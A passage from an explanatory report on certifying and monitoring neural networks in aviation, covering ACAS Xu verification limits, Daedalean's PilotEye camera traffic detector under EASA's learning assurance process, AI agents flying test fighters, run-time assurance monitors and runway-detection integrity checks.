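The proof also does not cover sensor errors. It concerns the numbers that enter the network, which may not match the real positions of the aircraft. ACAS Xu allows for this uncertainty by taking several weighted estimates of the situation and averaging the scores, but averaging can undo a property that holds for each estimate. Suppose the system is unsure whether an intruder is slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and gives each possibility equal weight. If the intruder is on the left, a right turn scores 10 out of 10, "clear of conflict" scores 9 and a left turn scores 0. If it is on the right, the two turns swap scores. A turn is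 best in either case, but the average is 5 for each turn and 9 for "clear of conflict", so the system would advise the latter. Such scores may be unlikely for an intruder close ahead, but property 3 does not exclude them.

Computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct.

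### Proofs about whole encounters

Reluplex checks properties of one advisory at a time, which engineers call open-loop properties. An encounter may end in a collision even if every advisory is reasonable by itself, because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. For example, a network might advise a left turn and then, a few seconds later, a right turn that could leave the aircraft heading for the intruder.

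A closed-loop analysis includes the aircraft's movement. In one method, the analyst starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and works out which advisories the network could issue for them. The analyst then calculates every position the aircraft could reach by the next advisory, and repeats the process until the encounter is over. If no near collision appears in any of these sets, none can happen under the assumptions of the analysis. To keep the calculation manageable, the sets usually have to include some positions the aircraft couldn't reach, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

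Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) addressed this problem in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because simulations could test only a finite number of encounters. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop properties for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

The early ACAS Xu networks did worse, and Bak and Tran (2022) judged them unsafe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They point out that most earlier work had examined open-loop properties instead of collision avoidance itself. Their result for the prototype networks does not show that the standardised system, which uses tables, is unsafe. But it does show that proving a list of properties may establish little about whether a network prevents collisions.

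When a system is too complicated to prove safe, engineers can search for failures instead. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a collision. This can reveal dangerous encounters that random simulation would rarely produce, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

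### Falling back on the table

Compressing the table into a network alone loses some information, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. A safety net keeps the original table entries for situations where the network might be wrong. If the current situation is among the stored entries, the system uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's. This resembles a run-time monitor, except that the engineers have worked out in advance where it must intervene.

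Damour and colleagues proposed such a design for ACAS Xu in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, they divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advisories in each box were consistent with the table's. A fast approximate tool did most of the checking, and they used Reluplex and another exact tool on the boxes it left undecided. If the proof failed for a box, they put its table entries into the safety net. The design covered every point inside the boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left.

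Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used a simpler method for HCAS and VCAS in 2026. They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The combined system therefore agrees with the tables at every grid point, although worse networks need a longer list of corrections.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
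|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers. They need to produce one advisory per second, and on a desktop computer they take less than a tenth of a millisecond to do so.

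The savings in space are less impressive than they seem. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4,096 MiB for the ACAS Xu table, but that table covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety nets are larger than the lists they could replace. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage could reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which is less than the list would take. The HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list.

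The networks are also less useful than the originals in one respect, because they don't output scores. Christensen and colleagues trained them to give only the best advisory, which improved their accuracy. Julian and colleagues had kept the scores because ACAS Xu needs them to average over uncertain sensor readings.

The 2026 guarantee applies only at the grid points. The system moves any other input to the nearest grid point. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees in direction, so the system treats an intruder 4 degrees to the left as if it were straight ahead. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with about 54,000 in HCAS. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of the size of a certified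 system.

Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee safety, since simulated aircraft following the ACAS Xu table still had near collisions. If real intruders manoeuvre differently from those in the encounter model, the table may give bad advice, and a network that copies it perfectly will give the same advice. The method also requires a table of right answers. Nobody could compile one for a camera used to detect other aircraft, because there are far too many possible images.

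## Certifying a camera system that looks for other aircraft

A neural network that looks for other aircraft in camera images has no table of right answers to copy, so its makers need another kind of evidence that it works. The Swiss company Daedalean has spent years gathering such evidence for PilotEye, an aeroplane system it developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, and for Ailumina Vista, a helicopter system.

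### What the system does

Most traffic displays in light aircraft rely on radio signals from other aircraft, but gliders, balloons, drones and birds often send none. PilotEye looks for them with a camera on the outside of the aircraft. A neural network picks out objects in the images, sometimes from only a few pixels, and the system alerts the pilot to possible hazards. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but gets worse as visibility falls.

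The pilot still has to judge whether the object is a threat and decide how to avoid it. Unlike ACAS Xu, PilotEye doesn't advise a turn. Daedalean was working on avoidance guidance in 2025, according to the company's account in AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025).

According to a product listing on SourceHere, Ailumina Vista has undergone over 1,200 hours of flight testing and extensive simulation, and can track up to 36 moving objects at once. By the 3/n rule, 1,200 hours without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen no more than once every 400 hours on average.

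Avidyne applied to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in December 2021. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne asked for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, and EASA would validate the approval at the same time. Daedalean planned to launch PilotEye in 2023. Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that he still expected approval that year, but said the system's novelty put the date at some risk. By June 2025 Daedalean expected approval at the end of 2025.

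In October 2025, AOPA reported that neither regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. PilotEye had passed two of its four audits, and the third had begun that summer. These audits normally cover, in order, the plans, the development work, the verification and the final evidence. The regulators therefore still had to finish examining the verification, which is probably the hardest part of certifying a neural network.

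The European defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement of the completed purchase, Destinus (2026) promised to keep supporting civil aviation, but most of the uses it listed were military. It also put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. Destinus called Daedalean's technology "certified" in the announcement but named no certificate and didn't mention PilotEye. As of October 2026, nearly five years after the application, no one appears to have publicly announced that either product has approval.

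### Why the makers sought level C

Aviation grades each function from A to E according to the harm its failure could cause. This grade, the design assurance level, determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The usual scheme for large airliners is:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
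| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every statement and decision, with each condition shown to affect the decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
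| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | No requirement |

The rates apply to failures of the aircraft's functions, while the levels govern only how engineers develop the software. Rules for small aeroplanes are less strict. For the lightest single-engine ones, the FAA's guidance allows a major failure once in 10,000 hours.

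A mid-air collision is catastrophic, but the justification for level C is that the system is an additional aid. If it misses a glider, the pilot is in the same position as without it and still has a duty to look out. Daedalean links level C to this use, and expects that a later system that flies the aircraft by itself could need level A.

This reasoning depends on pilots continuing to look out for other aircraft. Suppose an unaided pilot spots 60% of converging gliders in time and the system detects 90%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If the pilot comes to rely on the display and spots only 10%, they miss 9%, still far fewer than the 40% missed without the system. But suppose the system detects only 30% of gliders against some types of landscape. Then a pilot who keeps looking out misses 28% with the system's help, while one who relies on the display misses 63%, more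 than the 40% the first pilot would miss alone. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and for PilotEye this could undermine the reason for choosing level C.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. Engineers start with what the system must do, break this down into detailed software requirements and write code for each one. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of aviation software certification.

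A reviewer can check each part of the code for the requirement "warn the pilot if another aircraft will pass within 500 feet in the next 30 seconds". One part calculates the two paths, another finds the smallest distance between them and a third compares that distance with 500 feet. The code of a neural network that must "detect a glider within two kilometres" only multiplies and adds numbers, and with other parameters the same code could recognise cats. The network's millions of parameters make it a glider detector, and no reviewer can say which of them meet the requirement.

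DO-178C allows engineers to store data separately from code if they check that each item has the correct value. They can do this for a table of runway lengths, but a single neural network parameter has no correct value to check against, because many different sets of parameters could detect gliders equally well.

The coverage tests in the table above also become nearly useless. Engineers use them to find code that no test has run. A network runs almost all of its code on every image, so a single photograph of an empty sky could satisfy most of the level C requirement without showing whether the network can detect anything.

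Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive at the time, told the pilots' association AOPA that the network stays fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes test results repeatable and rules out unexpected learning in flight. But a fixed network can still be unpredictable on new images, detecting a glider in one and missing it in another that looks almost identical.

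DO-178C still works for the code that runs the network, tracks objects from image to image and draws the display, but it leaves a gap for the network's parameters. EASA proposes to fill that gap with learning assurance, a development process that applies similar discipline to the data and the training.

### From an aircraft's failure limit to a requirement on the network

The process begins with a requirement on the network, which has to come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. A network will miss some aircraft in new images even if its developers make no mistakes, so the assessment needs a numerical allowance for these misses. The following example uses invented figures:

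1. The safety assessment classes a missed warning as a major failure, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours.
2. The aircraft meets a converging aircraft that only the camera could detect once every 1,000 flight hours. The system may therefore miss 1 in 100 of these encounters.
3. The engineers reserve half of this allowance for broken cameras, dirty lenses and computer faults. The network and the tracking software may miss the other half, or 1 in 200 encounters.
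4. The camera takes 20 images before it is too late to warn the pilot. The tracking software gives a warning if the network finds the aircraft in at least four of them.

A network that misses the aircraft in half of all images could still meet the requirement if its misses were independent. The chance of it finding the aircraft in fewer than four of the 20 images would be about 0.13%, well below the 0.5% allowed.

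In reality the misses are not independent, because all 20 images show the same aircraft against a similar background. Suppose that in 1% of encounters a dark aircraft is flying above dark forest, and the network misses it in every image. The system then misses about 1.1% of encounters, more than twice the allowed rate, although the share of images in which the network misses the aircraft rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The requirement therefore has to apply to encounters, and a high score on single images cannot show that the network meets it.

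Engineers can demonstrate a miss rate of at most 1 in 200 with 95% confidence by flying 600 encounters without a miss. At the assumed encounter rate, 1,200 hours of ordinary flying would include about one encounter, so engineers would have to stage nearly all 600 with a second aircraft. The encounters would also need the right mix of aircraft, backgrounds, light and weather.

The requirement also depends on where the aircraft flies. Near a busy gliding club, it might have such an encounter every 100 hours instead of every 1,000. The same network would miss ten times as many aircraft per flight hour, even if each encounter were no harder.

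False warnings need a limit too. At 10 images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour. If pilots will accept one false warning every 10 hours, no more than one image in 360,000 can cause a false warning. The tracking software can remove errors that appear in a single image, but a mark on the lens may look like an aircraft for the whole flight.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. They did this in two joint projects. The first ended in March 2020 and used a camera system for landing as its example. The second ended in May 2021 and used Daedalean's traffic detection, and Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe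 the steps:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system, as they would for other software.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and process separate datasets for training, validation and final testing, according to the requirements.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they decide which network designs to try, how to measure performance and how to choose the best network.
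4. **Training.** They train candidate networks, compare them on the validation data and select one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the chosen network on the test data and study its failures, which then enter the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification on the aircraft's computer.** They check that the converted network still performs well enough, runs fast enough and fits in the memory.
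8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** They confirm that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. **Verification of the system.** They test the whole system against its original requirements.

The process gives auditors something definite to check at each step. For example, they can ask whether any test images came from the same flights as the training images, and how many networks the developers tried on the test data. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several networks without careful control can invalidate the performance guarantees, because the best score may partly reflect luck.

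Checking whether the data are representative is much harder. EASA commissioned a research project on this and related problems from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP*, the project's 2024 summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. The researchers tried academic methods and commercial tools, but none could isolate even a subset of these factors. They found the methods useful but "fuzzy", with results that needed rigorous expert analysis.

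This is a serious gap because the rest of the process relies on the data. In the earlier example, a dataset could have the right proportions of gliders, forests and dark aircraft and still contain no dark aircraft above a forest. An expert who thought of this combination could check for it, but there are too many combinations to check them all.

Moving the network to the aircraft's computer can also change its performance. Engineers may store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes the outputs. An object that only just counted as an aircraft on the development computer may then fall just below the threshold. A slower computer can also make the system miss more aircraft. In the earlier example, if the aircraft's computer can process only 10 of the 20 images, the chance of missing an aircraft rises from 0.13% to 17%, even with the same network and the same rule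 for warnings. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move.

Daedalean helped design the process regulators may use to judge its products, which is a reason for caution. The reports state that they don't commit EASA to any future approval, and EASA needed to learn from a company with a real system. But the process would be more convincing if a company that didn't help write it had also taken a product through to approval.

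### How tight the generalisation bounds are

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data its developers measured it on. It holds with a stated confidence if the examples are independent and the new data come from the same distribution.

The simplest kind uses test data that played no part in training. If a network has an error rate of e on n independent test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

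e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.2 percentage points. That is too loose for the traffic detector, which may miss only 0.5% of encounters, though it would be good enough for many consumer products. Even if the detector missed nothing in the test, this formula would require about 60,000 encounters, compared with 600 under the 3/n rule. The formula is looser because it has to hold for any error rate, while the 3/n rule applies only to a test without failures.

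Each example in these calculations is an encounter, so a million images from 50 encounters provide only 50 independent examples. Developers can easily overestimate how much evidence their video contains.

Other bounds try to guarantee performance from the training data. They have to allow for memorisation, which is easier for a more flexible network. A classical measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples for which some setting of the parameters can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With n training examples, the true error rate exceeds the training error by at most

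√([d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n).

For large networks, d is often at least as large as the number of parameters. If d is 1 million, then 10 million independent training examples give a gap of 63 percentage points, and 100 million give 25. Reducing the gap to 0.5 points would take about 600 billion, so the bound, though mathematically correct, is of no practical use here.

Researchers have developed tighter bounds. Galibert and colleagues surveyed several families of them and listed misunderstanding such bounds among the main pitfalls in developing these models. Some measures that use the size of a network's parameters are negatively correlated with how well networks generalise. For a network of PilotEye's size, a large, independent set of test encounters probably still provides the most useful evidence.

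Like other test results, these bounds don't cover distribution shift, such as a change from summer flights to low winter sun over snow.

### The rules in autumn 2026

Europe doesn't yet have final rules for machine learning in aircraft. EASA drafted its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and published it in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September.

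EASA sorts applications by how much the human does. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and Level 3 software operates with little or no human intervention. PilotEye appears to belong to Level 1. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it applies to models that learn from a fixed body of data, with or without labels, and defers generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

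In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. The paper is technical guidance and a basis for future rules, so it gives developers an idea of what EASA may eventually expect, but it doesn't give them an established route to approval.

A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to give developers of trained models a detailed process that regulators could accept, much as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. The standard was still a draft in 2025. It doesn't appear in EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work, so it probably isn't yet an accepted way to show compliance.

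The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* sets out guiding principles and leaves detailed requirements to later guidance and individual projects. It distinguishes models that have finished learning, such as PilotEye's, from models that continue to learn in service. The FAA recognises that its existing methods don't fit because, in words quoted by AIN, "the implementation is learned, rather than designed".

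EASA's current material is more specific about operating conditions. The agency expects evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal and borderline cases. It also suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for. For PilotEye, the answer might include flying at night or when visibility is below a certain distance.

Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance on unfamiliar inputs as requiring supervision of conditions in flight and a check that they match the training distribution. A traffic detector could measure haze or brightness and warn the pilot when it is no longer reliable. These measurements wouldn't reveal that the detector might miss the dark aircraft above the forest if flights over forests in good light were common in the training data.

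EASA also wants regulators to ask how an operator will detect worsening performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. This is difficult for a traffic detector because a missed aircraft usually leaves no record. Operators could partly solve this by comparing the camera's detections with the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. Each broadcasting aircraft would provide a test case with little extra work. But these aircraft are often larger and faster than gliders and drones, so a good result for them might not apply to the objects PilotEye is most needed for.

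### What remains out of reach

Pilot aids such as PilotEye are the most realistic candidates for approval. Systems that keep learning in flight are much further from approval because each change to their parameters would create a version that nobody had tested. EASA's first proposal does not cover networks trained by reinforcement learning or aircraft that fly without human oversight.

The safety requirement is also much harder to meet without a pilot. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the system alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, and 1 in 100 missed encounters ends in a collision. To stay below one collision in a billion flight hours, the system could miss no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 staged encounters without a miss, and another 30,000 if the developers retrained the network and could not reuse the earlier evidence.

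The approval process is also new. Gouverneur told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before Daedalean's application, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. A small company has to pay its engineers while the two regulators work out what to require. EASA recommends early technical discussions to avoid late surprises, and says the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

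Proportionality is a sensible way to limit the cost of approval, since a pilot aid shouldn't need the same evidence as an autopilot. Delaying approval also reduces safety if the aid would have prevented collisions. But proportionality doesn't give developers a way to show that a dataset is representative. Until there is an accepted method, each approval will depend heavily on the judgement of the experts who examine the data.

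## Learned flight control and landing guidance with run-time monitors

PilotEye only shows a pilot where to look. Some military test programmes have gone further and let learned models fly fighter aircraft, with a human pilot on board to take over if necessary. A run-time monitor can take over in place of the pilot.

### Learned models at the controls of a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, teams in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, loaded learned agents into it and let them fly it over several days. These agents are models that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), they fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights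 against real F-16s with human pilots, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first of their kind.

The agents learned by trial and error in what the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, called "billions" of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the agents flew. Without them, an agent trained only to win might have tried turns that would break a real wing.

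The developers knew about that gap between simulation and flight in advance, but others appeared only in the air. Hefron said after the first flights that there had been no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he had expected. DARPA didn't say what the differences were.

A safety pilot on board could disengage the agent at any time, much as the makers of automated cars have relied on human drivers. The team also started the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course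 would meet in 1.1 seconds, and a safety pilot would have to act well before then.

These flights show that a test team can operate an unproven agent without an accident, but they are weak evidence of the agent's reliability. Kohler counts 21 test flights. If none had a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen on no more than about one flight in seven. The evidence for any single version is weaker still, because the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing, so no version flew all 21 flights. By comparison, the limit for catastrophic failures on an airliner is one in a billion flight hours.

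The conditions were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat. So the agents presumably didn't have to find their opponent with a radar or camera, which is much of what makes PilotEye difficult.

Later flights have used more ordinary aircraft. Sweden's Saab said in 2025 that an AI had flown a Gripen E in combat tests against a real fighter pilot. In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 that the Air Force and DARPA had taken from the operational fleet and modified under a programme called VENOM. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) says that the modified aircraft made their first flights in June to check that they worked safely, and that pilots monitor the agents from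 the cockpit. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) says that the pilot can switch between human and AI control, and that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software.

DARPA (2026) presents the VENOM flights as progress in the infrastructure for developing combat AI. The programme that will use these aircraft still has to address whether combat AI agents are trustworthy. In September 2026 Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter. CNA's *Dassault Aviation tests AI algorithms on Rafale fighter jet* reports that the company gave no details of the tests or what the algorithms did, so it is unclear whether either controlled the aircraft.

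### Switching to a simple backup

Engineers call the software version of this arrangement run-time assurance. It has four parts: a learned controller that nobody has to trust, a monitor that checks for danger, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and a rule for when to switch. This design is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on millions of learned parameters. The safety net for ACAS Xu uses the same idea, with the original table as the backup.

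F-16s already carry a similar system for human pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and the pilot isn't avoiding it, a program takes control and steers clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine says this has saved a number of lives.

The hard part is the switching rule, because the monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and the backup can pull it out along an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres. The aircraft loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or 134 metres, before it levels off. If the monitor takes a second to react, the aircraft loses another 100 metres, so the switch must begin at least 234 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, it must begin at least 673 metres up. A rule that switched at 300 metres would work in the first dive but fail in the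 second, even if the altimeter was perfect and the backup worked as designed.

A simple formula shows how the parts combine. Suppose the learned controller causes a dangerous situation λ times per hour, the monitor misses a fraction m of these situations, and the backup fails to recover from a fraction b of the rest. The accident rate is then

λ[m + (1 − m)b].

If λ, m and b are all 1 in 1,000, there are about two accidents per million hours, which is 2,000 times the airliner limit. A perfect monitor would only halve the rate, because the backup would still fail as often. To meet the limit with this controller, the sum of m and b could be no more than about one in a million.

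In this formula, m is the monitor's miss rate in situations where the learned controller fails, which tests in ordinary flight don't measure. If the monitor and the controller share a camera, m could be much higher than the miss rate found in those tests.

False alarms add risk too. If the monitor needlessly hands control to the backup once every 10 hours, and the backup causes an accident in one of every million such handovers, false alarms alone cause one accident per 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. An oversensitive monitor is therefore safe only if the backup is extremely reliable in ordinary flight as well as in emergencies.

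Designers can have the monitor check whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Hsu and colleagues that takes suggestions for the fallback strategy from an untrusted learned controller, then verifies the strategy by simulating it forward while the system is running. The check doesn't rely on a fixed altitude or distance, but the simulation has to predict the vehicle's motion correctly. If ice has made an aircraft climb more slowly than the simulation assumes, the check may approve an escape that no longer works.

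### Finding a runway and checking the answer

A monitor for dives can compare a few measurements with well-known physics. A camera that guides a landing is harder to check, because the aircraft may have no other way to get the right answer. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by using the known shape of the runway.

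The network finds the four corners of the runway in an image. The real corners' positions are known, so the system can calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from where the corners appear in the image. This calculation is more sensitive to small errors at low altitude, where accuracy matters most.

For each corner, the network produces a coarse map of scores, turns the scores into probabilities and averages the positions, weighted by those probabilities, so the result can fall between pixels. Three network designs had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with this method, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional final layer. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

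The network also predicts how large its error is likely to be. For each coordinate it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. If the true position is y, the training penalty for that coordinate is, apart from a constant,

½[(y − μ)/σ]² + ln σ.

If the estimate is wrong by 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 for a predicted σ of 1 pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 2.3 for 10 pixels. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors, and it rises when the network is overconfident or underconfident.

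A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, the true position should lie below the network's 90% mark in 90% of images. Valentin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day of the year is calibrated but not much use. A good model must also be sharp, meaning it gives narrow ranges when it can. The landing network's typical σ was about 1 pixel, and it was close to calibrated but slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical version might increase every σ by about 20%.

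The system then uses these values of σ to check whether the four corners make sense together. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use a similar test to find faulty satellite signals:

1. The system finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
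3. It compares these positions with the network's predictions, divides each difference by its σ, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for having fitted the position to the same predictions.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare numbers for the check. If the network's errors follow its stated bell curves, the chance that the total exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2), so engineers can choose t for any false alarm rate they want. A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images, and 27.6 rejects one in a million.

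These rates are very sensitive to calibration. If each σ should be 20% larger, as in this study, the total comes out 1.44 times too large. A threshold meant to reject one good image in a million would then reject about 68. At 30 images a second, that means a false alarm every 8 minutes instead of every 9 hours. Values of σ that are too large make real faults harder to detect.

To test the check, Valentin and colleagues simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits the resulting corners, and the totals for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal images.

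This result is promising but covers only one large fault. The check can't detect errors that look like a different aircraft position, and with only two spare numbers, many errors do. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. The four corners fit together perfectly, so the check accepts them and the system reports a position well to one side of the true one. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the errors in the corners become more correlated, and that it can fail completely. Using eight points on the runway instead of four would leave ten spare numbers, which would help with independent errors but not with the parallel runway.

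The data also limit what the study shows. Valentin and colleagues cropped each image around the runway beforehand, so they didn't test whether a system could find the runway in the full picture. They split the training and validation images at random, so views of the same runway could be in both sets. The later LARD 2.0 dataset keeps all images of an airport in the same set. They say further studies need to test the method on real-world images.

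### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The network's own σ is least trustworthy when the image is unlike anything in its training data, because the network may then be confident and badly wrong. Hodge and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detectors built into the model, which are efficient but share its weaknesses, from separate algorithms wrapped around it, which are more independent. The main kinds differ in what they measure:

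| Kind of detector | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | How strongly the model prefers one answer | Models can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs |
| Distance or density | How far the input, or the model's internal signals for it, lies from the training examples | Often works poorly with large or complex data |
| Reconstruction | How badly a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs rebuilds this one | Less accurate for inputs at the edge of the familiar range |
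| Disagreement | How much several models differ | Too approximate for most safety-critical uses in operation, according to Hodge and colleagues |
| Dynamics | Whether the vehicle responds to its controls as it did in training | Reacts only after the response has changed |

The last kind is useful because it can notice some changes, such as icing, that leave a single input looking normal.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao of five monitoring methods, none of which did best across all datasets and models. The best overall was one of the simplest, which uses only the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer.

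Every detector produces a score, and engineers must choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose that the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of unfamiliar images follow one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The trade-off is then:

| Alarm threshold | Familiar images that cause a false alarm | Unfamiliar images that the detector misses |
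|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 4.75 | 1 in a million | 96% |

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate, which might look good in a research paper, would raise more than one false alarm a second on a camera taking 30 images a second. Moving the threshold far enough to make the false alarm rate tolerable would make the detector miss nearly everything. Only a better detector, or evidence from several images with reasonably independent errors, can reduce both false alarms and misses. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers set numerical targets for both rates at the start of a project instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

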